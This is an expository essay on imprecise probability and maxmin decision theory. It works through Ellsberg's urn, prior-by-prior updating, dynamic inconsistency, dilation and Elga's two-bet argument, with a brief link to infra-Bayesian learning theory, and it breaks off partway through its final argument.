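# Imprecise probability, infra-Bayesian decision theory and the problem of dynamic inconsistency

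## What is an imprecise belief, and why hold one?

A standard Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with a single probability measure and picks the option with the highest expected value under it. Theories of imprecise probability replace the single measure with a set of measures. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use these theories, mostly for problems where an agent knows something about the chances but not enough to settle on a number.

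The best-known way to act on such a set is to rate every option by its worst expected value. An agent that does this may choose a plan and then want to drop it after hearing news it had expected all along. Economists and philosophers have proposed several fixes. One of the newer ones is infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda on the theory of learning agents.

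### An urn with 90 balls

A *state* is one complete way things could turn out, and an *event* is a set of states, such as "the ball is not red". A *probability measure* gives every event a number from 0 to 1. The event containing all the states gets 1, and the numbers add up for events that cannot happen together. An *act* is a payoff for each state; a bet is the simplest example. Payoffs here are in units of utility, a scale on which twice the number is worth twice as much to the agent. The *expected utility* of an act $f$ under a measure $P$ weights each payoff by the probability of its state:

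$$E_P[f] = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, f(\omega)$$

An agent with one measure, its *prior*, chooses the act for which this sum is largest.

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. P(red) is 1/3, but P(black) is some unknown $p$ between 0 and 2/3, and P(yellow) is $2/3 - p$.

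The natural way to represent this knowledge is with the set of all measures $(1/3,\ p,\ 2/3-p)$ for $p$ in [0, 2/3]. This is a *credal set*, a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability measures that represents one state of belief. A closed set contains its limit points, and a convex set contains every weighted average of its members. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that enlarging a set to make it closed and convex does not change any of its worst-case values.

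Each member of the credal set $C$ gives an act its own expected value. The smallest of these values is the act's *lower expectation*, and the largest is its upper expectation:

$$\underline{E}[f] = \min_{P \in C} E_P[f] \qquad\qquad \overline{E}[f] = \max_{P \in C} E_P[f]$$

Ellsberg offered two choices. The first is between a bet on red and a bet on black, and the second is between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". A winning bet pays 100 dollars, which we count as utility 1, and a losing bet pays nothing, which we count as utility 0.

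| Bet on | Pays if red | Pays if black | Pays if yellow | Expected value | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 1 | 0 | $p$ | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | $1 - p$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A bet on yellow alone has a lower expectation of 0, just like the bet on black, but a bet that covers both colours has a lower expectation of 2/3. The measure that is worst for black is best for yellow, so no single measure gives both worst cases. Lower expectations therefore do not add up as ordinary expectations do, and much of the theory depends on this.

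Ellsberg found that people very often preferred red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single prior yields both preferences. If $p$ is the probability of black, the first requires $1/3 > p$ and the second requires $2/3 > 1 - p$, or $p > 1/3$. Letting the agent doubt that exactly a third of the balls are red does not help. With any probabilities $r$, $b$ and $y$ for the three colours, the first preference requires $r > b$ and the second requires $r + y < b + y$, which simplifies to $r < b$. An agent that maximises lower expectation makes both of the usual choices, because it compares 1/3 with 0 in the first and 2/3 with 1/3 in the second.

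The cancelling of $y$ corresponds to an axiom of Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two acts pay the same amount in some event, the size of that amount should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg's two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, which is 0 for both bets in the first pair and 1 for both in the second, so the usual answers violate the principle. Some of the people Ellsberg questioned never violated it. Others did, felt guilty and reconsidered. But a number of people whom he thought sophisticated and reasonable, including Savage when last tested, kept their choices after working through the conflict.

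Ellsberg admitted that this evidence was informal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), many later experiments found the same pattern, though some suggest that it is rarer than commonly thought. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a rival explanation, that people reason that anyone who offers them a bet probably has an edge. A game-theoretic model of this reasoning produces Ellsberg's choices with ordinary precise probabilities. If they are right, the choices are poor evidence about how people represent uncertainty, but it is still an open question whether a credal set is a sensible belief for someone who knows that the draw is honest.

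### The preferences behind the worst-case rule

*Maxmin expected utility* is the rule of choosing the act with the highest lower expectation. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) identified the preferences that correspond to this rule in a working paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, and their journal article followed in 1989. Without knowing those preferences, a reader may find the rule arbitrarily pessimistic.

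In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, acts pay out lotteries with known odds, so acts can be mixed. In each state, a half-and-half mixture of $f$ and $g$ pays a fair coin toss between their payoffs in that state. Several standard axioms require that the agent can rank all acts without cycles, that small changes in a mixture do not cause jumps in the ranking, and that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Expected utility theory adds a strong independence axiom, by which a preference for $f$ over $g$ must survive mixing both with any third act $h$. Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced this axiom with two conditions.

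*Certainty independence* keeps the axiom only where $h$ is constant, that is, where it pays the same in every state. The urn example shows why one might restrict the axiom this way. Let $f$ be the bet on red and $g$ the bet on black, and mix each half-and-half with a bet on yellow. The red mixture has expected value $(1-p)/2$, which can fall to 1/6, while the black mixture is worth 1/3 whatever $p$ is. The preference for red over black therefore flips, because mixing in yellow hedges the black bet but not the red one. A constant act cannot hedge any bet, so mixing with it gives the agent no reason to change its preference.

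*Uncertainty aversion* is the condition that if the agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, it likes a mixture of them at least as well as either. The bets on black and yellow each have a lower expectation of 0. A fair coin toss between them has expectation $p/2 + (2/3 - p)/2 = 1/3$ under every member of the set, so the agent strictly prefers the coin toss to either bet. An expected-utility maximiser never gains by randomising in this way.

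The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all of these axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a nonempty, closed and convex set $C$ of probability measures (finitely additive ones, in the general case) such that

$$f \succsim g \iff \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP \;\geq\; \min_{P \in C} \int u(g)\, dP$$

The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If the agent is not indifferent between all acts, $C$ is also unique.

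The harder half of the proof constructs $C$ from the preferences. It assigns each act the utility of a constant act that the agent likes equally well. The axioms imply that this valuation respects dominance, scales with the payoffs, rises by $c$ when every payoff rises by $c$, and values the sum of two acts at no less than the sum of their separate values. For each act, a separating-hyperplane argument then gives a probability measure under which that act's expected payoff equals its value and every other act's expected payoff is at least its own value. The set $C$ consists of these measures and all their averages and limits.

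$C$ comes from the agent's choices and need not match what the agent has been told about the urn. Any interval for $p$ with 1/3 strictly inside it yields Ellsberg's two preferences. An agent that considers only values between 0.3 and 0.4 therefore makes the same choices in Ellsberg's bets as one that admits every possible composition, and we would need further bets to tell them apart. The theorem also doesn't show whether the axioms are good ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler were motivated by the idea that a person may have too little information to form a prior, and so treats a set of priors as possible.

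Nor does the minimum commit the agent to thinking that the world is out to get it. Kosoy observes that the rule has the same mathematical structure as a zero-sum game, with an opponent who picks the worst measure in the set, but that this opponent merely represents caution about the *Knightian* part of the uncertainty. The term honours the economist Frank Knight and covers uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability. (Knight himself, as Ellsberg was amused to discover, thought that a man ignorant of an urn's proportions would have to bet as if the colours were equally likely.)

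### Readings of the set, and other rules of choice

One can accept credal sets without accepting maxmin. The philosopher Isaac Levi, to whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the term "credal set", cared most about what the set represents. A person might have an exact degree of belief but be unable to report it, or might have no exact degree of belief. Levi called the second case indeterminacy and considered it the interesting one. If the people who give Ellsberg's answers about the urn had a hidden exact value of $p$, a rational choice would maximise expected utility under that value, but no value of $p$ fits their answers. A credal set can therefore justify those choices only if the belief itself is indeterminate.

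The statistician Peter Walley made a similar distinction between an unknown correct probability and real indeterminacy. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) summarises how his account can also be read in terms of betting. In the precise theory, an agent has one fair price at which it would either buy or sell a bet. In the imprecise theory, it has a highest acceptable buying price (the lower expectation) and a lowest acceptable selling price (the upper expectation). For a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black, these prices are 0 and 2/3, and the agent does not trade between them. Walley thought that most such models capture only part of a person's dispositions to bet.

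Several other decision rules work with credal sets. *E-admissibility*, the rule associated with Levi, permits any act that maximises expected utility under at least one member of the set. Each of Ellsberg's four bets meets this condition when compared with the other bet in its pair, so the rule allows the usual choices without requiring them. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty*, note that E-admissibility, unlike maxmin, can leave the agent with several options that the rule cannot rank. *Hurwicz's rule* scores an act by a weighted average of its lower and upper expectations. In the urn example, any weight above one half on the lower expectation produces the usual choices.

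*Minimax regret* selects the act whose largest expected shortfall from the alternatives is smallest. It fits Ellsberg's data less well. In each of the two pairs, either bet can fall short of the other by as much as 1/3, so the agent is indifferent both times. The rule treats both pairs alike because regret depends only on differences between acts, and the payoff on yellow cancels in each difference.

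### Evidence too thin to fix a number

If a coin lands heads about fifty times in a hundred tosses, there is evidence for assigning a probability of one half to heads on the next toss. For a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed, symmetry suggests one half again, so a single probability measure gives the two beliefs the same number. The philosopher James Joyce, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, distinguishes the *balance* of evidence from its *weight*. The balance is the same for the two coins, but there is far more evidence about the first. Credal sets can represent this difference, because they allow the probability of heads to be exactly 1/2 for the first coin and anything in [0, 1] for the second.

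Defenders of precise probability can reply that the agent's conditional probabilities already reflect the difference in weight, since one more head hardly changes the belief about the familiar coin but changes the belief about the other coin a lot. That seems right about representation, but it doesn't help with choice. A single bet on a single toss has an expected value of one half with either coin, so the agent has no reason to prefer the familiar one. How much this counts against the precise model depends on whether one finds that preference reasonable, and someone convinced by the sure-thing principle will not.

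A related argument for imprecise beliefs is that they let an agent suspend judgement. If one side of a bet has expected value $e$, the other side has $-e$, so an agent with a single prior must find at least one side of every bet acceptable. An agent with a credal set can turn down both. For example, buying the ticket on black at a price of 1/3 has a lower expectation of −1/3, and so does selling it at that price.

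An interval can be wide because evidence is scarce or because it conflicts, so its width doesn't reliably measure how little evidence there is. If one witness reports that a coin is biased towards heads and an equally reliable witness reports that it is biased towards tails, there is plenty of evidence, but the interval is still wide. Ellsberg allowed for this in 1961. What he called ambiguity could come from scanty information, or from ample information that was unreliable or contradictory.

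### An environment too complex to be a hypothesis

The second motive would remain even with unlimited data. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over a class of hypotheses, each of which is a full probabilistic description of how its environment might behave. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among those hypotheses. If the prior gives the true environment positive probability, the learner's predictions converge on the truth as long as the learner follows a fixed policy. Without realizability, they may not converge.

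*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesian theory, gives an example in which a learner watches a sequence of coin tosses. The learner assumes that the tosses are independent and have an unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the sequence in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, the learner has the mechanism wrong, but its estimate settles at 1/2, which is tolerable. Suppose instead that the sequence runs in blocks of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven tosses the learner has seen five heads and gives the next one a probability of 2/3, but eight tails follow. It then gives tails a probability of about 0.65, and sixteen heads follow. The estimate never settles, and at the start of every block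 after the first it favours the wrong outcome.

Adding a hypothesis about doubling blocks would fix this particular learner. The general problem is harder, because an agent cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has. The real world presumably takes more, as does any environment that contains the agent.

A reader's comment under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questions whether this matters for learning. Suppose a function labels each graph with a number, which is either the size of its largest fully connected group of points or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general, yet a learner that can choose its own test case can tell the two hypotheses apart with one query, by submitting a graph in which every point connects to every other. The person replying in the same thread accepts this but calls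 such cases contrived. It seems implausible that a class of hypotheses that people could write down in practice, and that an agent could feasibly learn, would also contain an exact description of the universe. I find only a plausibility judgement for this in the exchange, not a proof, but it is hard to see where a counterexample would come from.

The same introduction includes a case in which the mismatch costs money. Omega, a very good predictor, picks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. A player may answer or decline; a right answer wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to his own mistakes, so he values each bet at 0.05 and plays. But Omega picks a question Bob will get wrong if there is one. Bob therefore wins only if he would have answered both correctly, which has probability 1/4, and he loses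 an average of 0.475 a round. Ingrid, who uses a credal set, allows for every way in which Omega's choice might depend on the answers. Every bet then has a negative lower expectation, so she declines. With the same credal set, she would also decline if the questions were picked by a coin toss, and would give up an expected gain of 0.05 a round.

A credal set can also serve as a hypothesis that describes part of an environment and leaves the rest open. One of Kosoy's examples concerns a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a stable number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. The hypothesis fixes the expected total and admits every distribution that agrees with it. The urn likewise has a known total and an unknown split, but repeated draws from it, with each ball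 put back, would gradually reveal the share of black balls. Years of traffic data may pin down the expected total without narrowing the possible splits for tomorrow.

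## How do sets of probabilities lead to inconsistent plans?

The lower expectations in the urn example so far are all calculated before the agent learns anything about the draw, but many decisions come in stages. Suppose someone draws the ball, announces whether it is yellow, and only then takes bets on the other two colours. The agent can plan its bet in advance or choose after the announcement. An agent with a single prior and Bayes' rule makes the same bet either way, but an agent with a credal set and the maxmin rule may plan one bet and then make the other.

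### Rankings before and after the news

$f \succsim g$ means that the agent likes act $f$ at least as much as $g$ beforehand, and $f \succsim_E g$ means that it does so after learning that event $E$ has occurred. The act $f_E h$ pays what $f$ pays in the states inside $E$ and what $h$ pays in the states outside it. For example, if $E$ is "not yellow", the bet on "black or yellow" pays the same as a bet on black inside $E$ and pays 1 outside it. That 1 is an *off-event payoff*, which is what the agent would have received if $E$ had not occurred.

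*Dynamic consistency* for the event $E$ is the condition that, for all acts $f$, $g$ and $h$,

$$f_E h \succsim g_E h \iff f_E h \succsim_E g_E h$$

The two acts have the same outcomes outside $E$, so the choice matters only if $E$ occurs. The condition requires the agent to rank them the same way before and after learning that $E$ has occurred. The left-to-right direction means that a plan the agent judged best is still best when the time comes to carry it out. The right-to-left direction means that the agent would have approved beforehand of whatever it prefers after learning $E$. Galanis (2021) studies the two directions separately in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, because only the second determines whether the agent welcomes free information.

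*Consequentialism* for $E$ is the condition that, for all acts $f$, $g$, $h$ and $k$,

$$f_E h \succsim_E g_E h \iff f_E k \succsim_E g_E k$$

Once the agent knows that $E$ has occurred, it makes no difference whether the payoffs outside $E$ were those of $h$ or those of $k$. In *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Pires (2002) adopts an axiom that makes an agent who has learned $E$ indifferent between any two acts that agree inside $E$.

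Payoffs outside $E$ could also affect the choice indirectly, if the ranking $\succsim_E$ varied with the plan the agent had adopted or the options it once had. Galanis uses "consequentialism" only for the condition that rules this out, and calls indifference between acts that agree inside $E$ "conditional preference". Here "consequentialism" covers both conditions. Writing the ranking as $\succsim_E$, with only the event as a subscript, already assumes that the agent's history doesn't affect it.

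Neither condition tells the agent how to revise a credal set. The most direct method is *prior-by-prior updating*, which applies Bayes' rule separately to every member:

$$C_E = \{\,P(\cdot \mid E) : P \in C,\ P(E) > 0\,\} \qquad \text{where} \qquad P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A \cap E)}{P(E)}$$

The agent discards the measures that gave $E$ probability zero, then ranks acts by their lowest expected value over $C_E$. Every measure in $C_E$ gives probability zero to the states outside $E$, so this agent satisfies consequentialism.

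Pires found the axiom that singles out this method among maxmin agents. Suppose that, after $E$, the agent is indifferent between $f$ and a sure payoff of $y$. Then, beforehand, it must be indifferent between a sure $y$ and an act that pays $f$ inside $E$ and $y$ outside it. If every member of $C$ gives $E$ a positive probability, a maxmin agent that satisfies consequentialism obeys this axiom exactly when it updates prior by prior. To see why prior-by-prior updating obeys it, write out the value of the second act:

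$$\min_{P \in C}\big[P(E)\,E_P[f \mid E] + (1-P(E))\,y\big] \;=\; y + \min_{P \in C} P(E)\big(E_P[f \mid E] - y\big)$$

If the lowest conditional expectation of $f$ is $y$, the bracket on the right is never negative and is zero for some member, so the whole expression equals $y$.

The axiom is a limited form of dynamic consistency because it connects the two rankings only when the off-event payoff equals the sure payoff in the comparison. Pires concedes that the updating method can look extreme, since the agent keeps using measures that gave the observed event a very small probability. She defends it as suited to a cautious agent, who would discard a measure only when sure it could not be the true one.

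### The conflict with Ellsberg's choices

Dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply the sure-thing principle for the event concerned, though each seems mild on its own. The proof takes three steps. Suppose that $f_E h \succsim g_E h$.

1. The two acts agree outside $E$, so dynamic consistency gives $f_E h \succsim_E g_E h$.
2. Consequentialism lets us replace $h$ by any other act $k$, so $f_E k \succsim_E g_E k$.
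3. These acts also agree outside $E$, so dynamic consistency, now read from right to left, gives $f_E k \succsim g_E k$.

The ranking made beforehand therefore cannot depend on the payoff the two acts share outside $E$, as the sure-thing principle requires.

Ellsberg's usual choices violate that principle when $E$ is "not yellow", so anyone who makes them must also violate dynamic consistency or consequentialism for this event. The proof does not use sets of measures or any particular updating rule, so the conflict arises for any theory that permits Ellsberg's choices.

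Galanis uses an urn of the same kind to show that the agent can't avoid the inconsistency by choosing a different later ranking. If it prefers red after hearing "not yellow", it contradicts its earlier ranking of the bets that pay 1 on yellow. If it prefers black, it contradicts its earlier ranking of the bets that pay 0 on yellow. Indifference contradicts both rankings, because both were strict.

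So far the argument has concerned one event. If an agent must satisfy both conditions for every event, the sure-thing principle holds everywhere, which rules out nearly all of the imprecise theory. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) proves that, given a few other weak axioms, the agent must maximize expected utility with a single prior and update it by Bayes' rule. *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993) proves a related result. It replaces the sure-thing principle in Savage's axioms with dynamic consistency and shows that the agent's beliefs must still be Bayesian.

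These theorems still allow imprecise beliefs in two cases. An agent may need dynamic consistency only for the announcements it expects, not for every event, or it may give up consequentialism. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) constructed update rules that give up consequentialism. Their updates depend on the choice problem as well as the event, which reconciles Ellsberg's choices with dynamic consistency.

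### Why one measure causes no trouble

For a single measure $P$ that gives $E$ a positive probability, the difference in value between two acts that agree outside $E$ is

$$E_P[f_E h] - E_P[g_E h] = P(E)\,\big(E_P[f \mid E] - E_P[g \mid E]\big)$$

The off-event payoffs cancel, and $P(E)$ is positive, so the difference has the same sign before and after the news.

This identity holds for each member of a credal set separately, so the inconsistency must come from the way the agent combines the members. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule under which an agent prefers $f$ to $g$ only if every measure in the set agrees. If two acts coincide outside $E$, the members all agree about them before learning $E$ exactly when they all agree afterwards. According to *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019), economists had long treated the equivalence of dynamic consistency and prior-by-prior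 updating in this model as a folk theorem. However, Bewley's rule leaves many acts unranked. In the urn example, the members disagree about red and black both before and after the announcement, so Bewley's agent has no preference between them at either time.

The maxmin rule ranks every pair of acts because it compares their worst values, which may come from different measures. The off-event payoff helps determine which measure is worst for each act. Once that payoff drops out of the calculation, a different measure may become the worst, and the ranking can change.

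### The urn as a decision tree

Epstein and Schneider's *Recursive multiple-priors* (2003) turned Ellsberg's urn into a two-stage problem. In a version that allows the full range of compositions, someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1 and the game ends. If it isn't, the agent must bet on red or on black, without randomising, and receives 1 if the bet wins and 0 otherwise.

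The agent can choose between two plans, "bet red if the ball is not yellow" and "bet black if the ball is not yellow". Over the whole game, the first pays the same as the bet on "red or yellow", and the second pays the same as the bet on "black or yellow". Their lower expectations beforehand are therefore 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

Then it hears "not yellow". Under a measure that gives black probability $p$, this event has probability $1/3 + p$. Bayes' rule gives

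$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + p}$$

As $p$ rises from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3, and the probability of black therefore rises from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation is now 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so the agent bets on red.

| Plan if the ball is not yellow | Pays if red | Pays if black | Pays if yellow | Lower expectation beforehand | Lower expectation after "not yellow" |
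|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| bet black | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

If the agent foresees this, it would want to commit in advance to betting on black. This commitment would raise the lower expectation of the game from 1/3 to 2/3, so the agent would pay up to 1/3 for a device that enforced it.

After the announcement, the black bet's worst case is the measure with $p = 0$, under which the urn contains no black balls. In that urn, 60 of the 90 balls are yellow, so before the announcement the agent had a 2/3 probability of winning without having to bet at all. This exactly offset having no chance of winning on black. After the announcement, the agent still considers this urn, but its calculation no longer includes the payoff on yellow. That payoff never helped the red bet in its worst case, which is an urn with no yellow balls both before and after the announcement.

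Whether the agent keeps to its plan depends on the off-event payoff. Suppose yellow pays $y$, between 0 and 1. The plan to bet red then has a lower expectation of 1/3, at $p = 2/3$, and the plan to bet black has a lower expectation of $2y/3$, at $p = 0$. The agent therefore plans on red if $y$ is below 1/2 and on black if $y$ is above 1/2. But prior-by-prior updating removes $y$ from the problem, so after learning "not yellow" the agent chooses red whatever the value of $y$, abandoning its plan if $y$ is above 1/2.

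The ranking reverses even with a narrower credal set that rules out an urn with no black balls. In the set Epstein and Schneider used, the probability corresponding to $p$ lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Beforehand, the plan to bet on red is worth 1/2 and the plan to bet on black is worth 2/3. After the announcement, the bet on red is worth 2/5 and the bet on black is worth 1/3. With this set, the agent would pay only up to 1/6 to bind itself.

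For a general interval from $a$ to $b$, with 1/3 strictly inside it, the agent plans on black in this game and then switches to red exactly when $ab < 1/9$. Any interval centred on 1/3 meets this condition, however narrow. The interval from 0.3 to 0.4 does not, because the product of its ends is 0.12, so an agent with that set plans on black and sticks to it. But if yellow pays 0 instead, the same agent plans on red, because red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0.3 at worst, and it switches to black after learning "not yellow". The three-step proof implies that the agent had to switch somewhere, because it still makes both of Ellsberg's usual choices.

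The ban on randomising simplifies the example, but the conflict would arise without it. If the agent could toss a fair coin to choose between red and black after the announcement, it would win with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contained, and it would prefer this to either bet. Before the announcement, the lower expectation of a plan to toss the coin is also 1/2, which is less than the 2/3 that black guarantees. The agent would therefore again abandon its plan to bet on black, and beforehand it would pay up to 1/6 to prevent itself from doing so.

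### Information with a negative value

The same arithmetic shows that the agent would pay up to 1/3 to avoid hearing the announcement before choosing, even though the announcement is free. If the agent chooses its colour before hearing the announcement, and the bet counts only if the ball is not yellow, it chooses black and secures 2/3. If it hears the announcement first, it bets on red, which is worth 1/3 when evaluated before the announcement.

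A Bayesian with a single prior never does this. Suppose that a free observation will reveal which one of the events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ has occurred. Then

$$\sum_i P(E_i)\,\max_f E_P[f \mid E_i] \;\geq\; \max_f \sum_i P(E_i)\,E_P[f \mid E_i] = \max_f E_P[f]$$

The left side is the value of choosing after the observation, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. Picking the best act for each possible observation cannot do worse on average than using the same act for all of them. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician I. J. Good each proved a version of this result.

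Galanis showed that, for a broad class of preferences that includes maxmin, information never has negative value for a single agent if and only if dynamic consistency holds in the direction from later preference to earlier preference. Suppose the agent strictly prefers $f$ beforehand but would choose $g$ after learning that an event occurred, and the two options give the same outcomes outside that event. If these are its only options, the agent does better, by its earlier standard, to choose without the news. Conversely, if the agent approves beforehand of every choice it would later make, letting it respond to the news cannot make its plan worse.

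He also proposed a weaker standard, on which information has some value if the agent likes some mixture of the informed and uninformed outcomes at least as much as the uninformed outcome alone. Some ambiguity-averse agents meet this standard, but the maxmin agent in the urn game does not. If a mixture puts weight $w$ on the outcome of betting red and $1-w$ on the outcome of betting black, its lower expectation is $(2-w)/3$, which falls as $w$ rises above zero.

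The agent loses only because it can choose again after hearing the announcement, not because of the announcement's content. If it could hear the announcement and also bind itself in advance to a response, it would lose nothing, since it could commit to black and still secure 2/3. This fits Siniscalchi's argument, made in reply to criticism by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that refusing free information reflects a trade-off between the value of information, which remains positive, and the value of commitment.

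### When every possible result makes a belief vaguer

In the urn game, the agent's beliefs about red and black were already imprecise before the announcement. With some credal sets, a probability that starts out exact becomes an interval whichever result the agent observes, an effect called *dilation*. Good described it in the 1970s, Walley discussed it in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study in 1993.

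Take a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, and toss them independently. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the second coin lands heads, which may be anything from 0 to 1. The coins *match* if both land heads or both land tails. For every value of $\theta$,

$$P(\text{match}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The agent knows almost nothing about the second coin, but it has an exact probability for a match.

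Now the agent looks at the fair coin. If it shows heads, the two coins match only if the second coin landed heads, which has probability $\theta$. If it shows tails, they match with probability $1-\theta$. Either way, the probability of a match can now be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knew beforehand that this would happen, and it has learned nothing about $\theta$ from the fair coin.

Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that costs 0.40 and pays 1 on a match. Before the agent looks, buying the ticket has an expected value of exactly 0.10, so it wants to buy. After it looks, the lower expectation of buying is −0.40 whichever result it sees, so it declines. If the offer stays open until after the look, looking eliminates the expected gain of 0.10, so the agent would pay up to 0.10 not to look.

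*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that this conflicts with the Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. It also violates the version of dynamic consistency that Epstein and Schneider use, under which an act that will be at least as good as another after every possible piece of news must be at least as good now. Here the agent prefers buying before the news, but prefers declining after either heads or tails.

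The reason is similar to the one in the urn. Before the agent looks, a ticket on a match amounts to letting a fair toss decide whether to bet on heads or tails for the second coin. This is a perfect hedge, because a bias that lowers the chance of winning one bet raises the chance of winning the other by the same amount. Once the agent sees how the fair coin landed, it holds only one of the two bets and has no protection against the unknown bias. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over $\theta$ would assign a match a probability of 1/2 before looking and after either result, and would buy the ticket in each case.

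Dilation is smaller when the agent is less ignorant. If $\theta$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, looking widens the probability of a match from exactly 1/2 to the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Buying the ticket at 0.45 is then worth 0.05 before the agent looks and −0.05 afterwards, so the agent would pay up to 0.05 not to look.

No single measure can produce this loss of precision, because under any one measure the probability of a match is an average of its probabilities after heads and after tails, so they cannot both be below 1/2. The worst case after heads comes from $\theta = 0$, and the worst case after tails comes from $\theta = 1$. Although the coins are independent, the fair coin and the match need not be, because heads on the fair coin makes a match more likely if $\theta$ is above 1/2 and less likely if it is below. The measures therefore disagree about how the two events are connected,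 and Seidenfeld and Wasserman found that dilation generally depends on this kind of disagreement.

An agent that knew the direction of the bias would not face the problem. If $\theta$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, a match still has probability 1/2 before the agent sees the fair coin. Heads on that coin raises the probability to between 0.6 and 0.9, and tails lowers it to between 0.1 and 0.4. If the ticket costs 0.40, the agent buys it after heads and declines it after tails. That policy has a lower expectation of 0.10 beforehand, the same as buying without looking, so the agent has no reason to pay to avoid the result.

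## Does the inconsistency show that imprecise beliefs are irrational?

An agent that pays to avoid free news is making a mistake, but the fault could lie in the maxmin rule, the updating method or the credal set. The philosopher Adam Elga blames the credal set. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he argues that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities, using an example that involves no news.

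### Two bets that cannot both lose

Elga begins with a case that favours imprecise beliefs. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. This evidence does not seem to support any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste, and an interval such as 10% to 80% seems more natural. But Elga objects that no acceptable rule determines how an agent with such a belief should act.

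Let $H$ be a proposition to which the agent's credal set gives probabilities $h$ from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers the agent bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. A loses 10 if $H$ is true and wins 15 otherwise, while B wins 15 if $H$ is true and loses 10 otherwise. The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming and learns nothing about $H$ between them.

| Bets accepted | Payoff if $H$ | Payoff if not $H$ | Expected value | Lower expectation |
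|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | $15 - 25h$ | −5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | $25h - 10$ | −7.5 |
| both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent with a single probability accepts A if $h$ is below 0.6 and B if $h$ is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. A maxmin agent that judges each bet alone refuses both, because the lowest expected value is −5 for A and −7.5 for B. It gets nothing, when accepting both would have given it 5 for certain. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both. He admits that he has no further argument for this and asks the reader to imagine such an agent.

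Some rules avoid the double refusal by replacing the interval with a single number. The midpoint rule, for example, assigns a value of exactly 45 to a ticket that pays 100 if $H$ is true. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to support a price of exactly 45.

Other rules tie the second choice to the first. Under one rule, the agent's beliefs narrow to fit whatever it has just done. Someone who puts on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket would then have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather. Under another, an agent that refuses A must also plan to accept B. Elga objects to this rule with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is now offered B, and in another she is offered only B. Her beliefs about $H$ and the amounts she could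 win or lose are the same in both. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in the first situation while leaving her free to refuse it in the second.

### An agent that looks ahead

The maxmin agent refuses both bets only if it ignores the connection between them. Since it knows that B is coming, it can work backwards from the second choice:

1. If it has accepted A, accepting B guarantees 5, while refusing B leaves it with A alone, which is worth −5 at worst. It would accept B.
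2. If it has refused A, accepting B is worth −7.5 at worst and refusing B is worth 0. It would refuse B.
3. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing A leads to 0, so it accepts A and then B.

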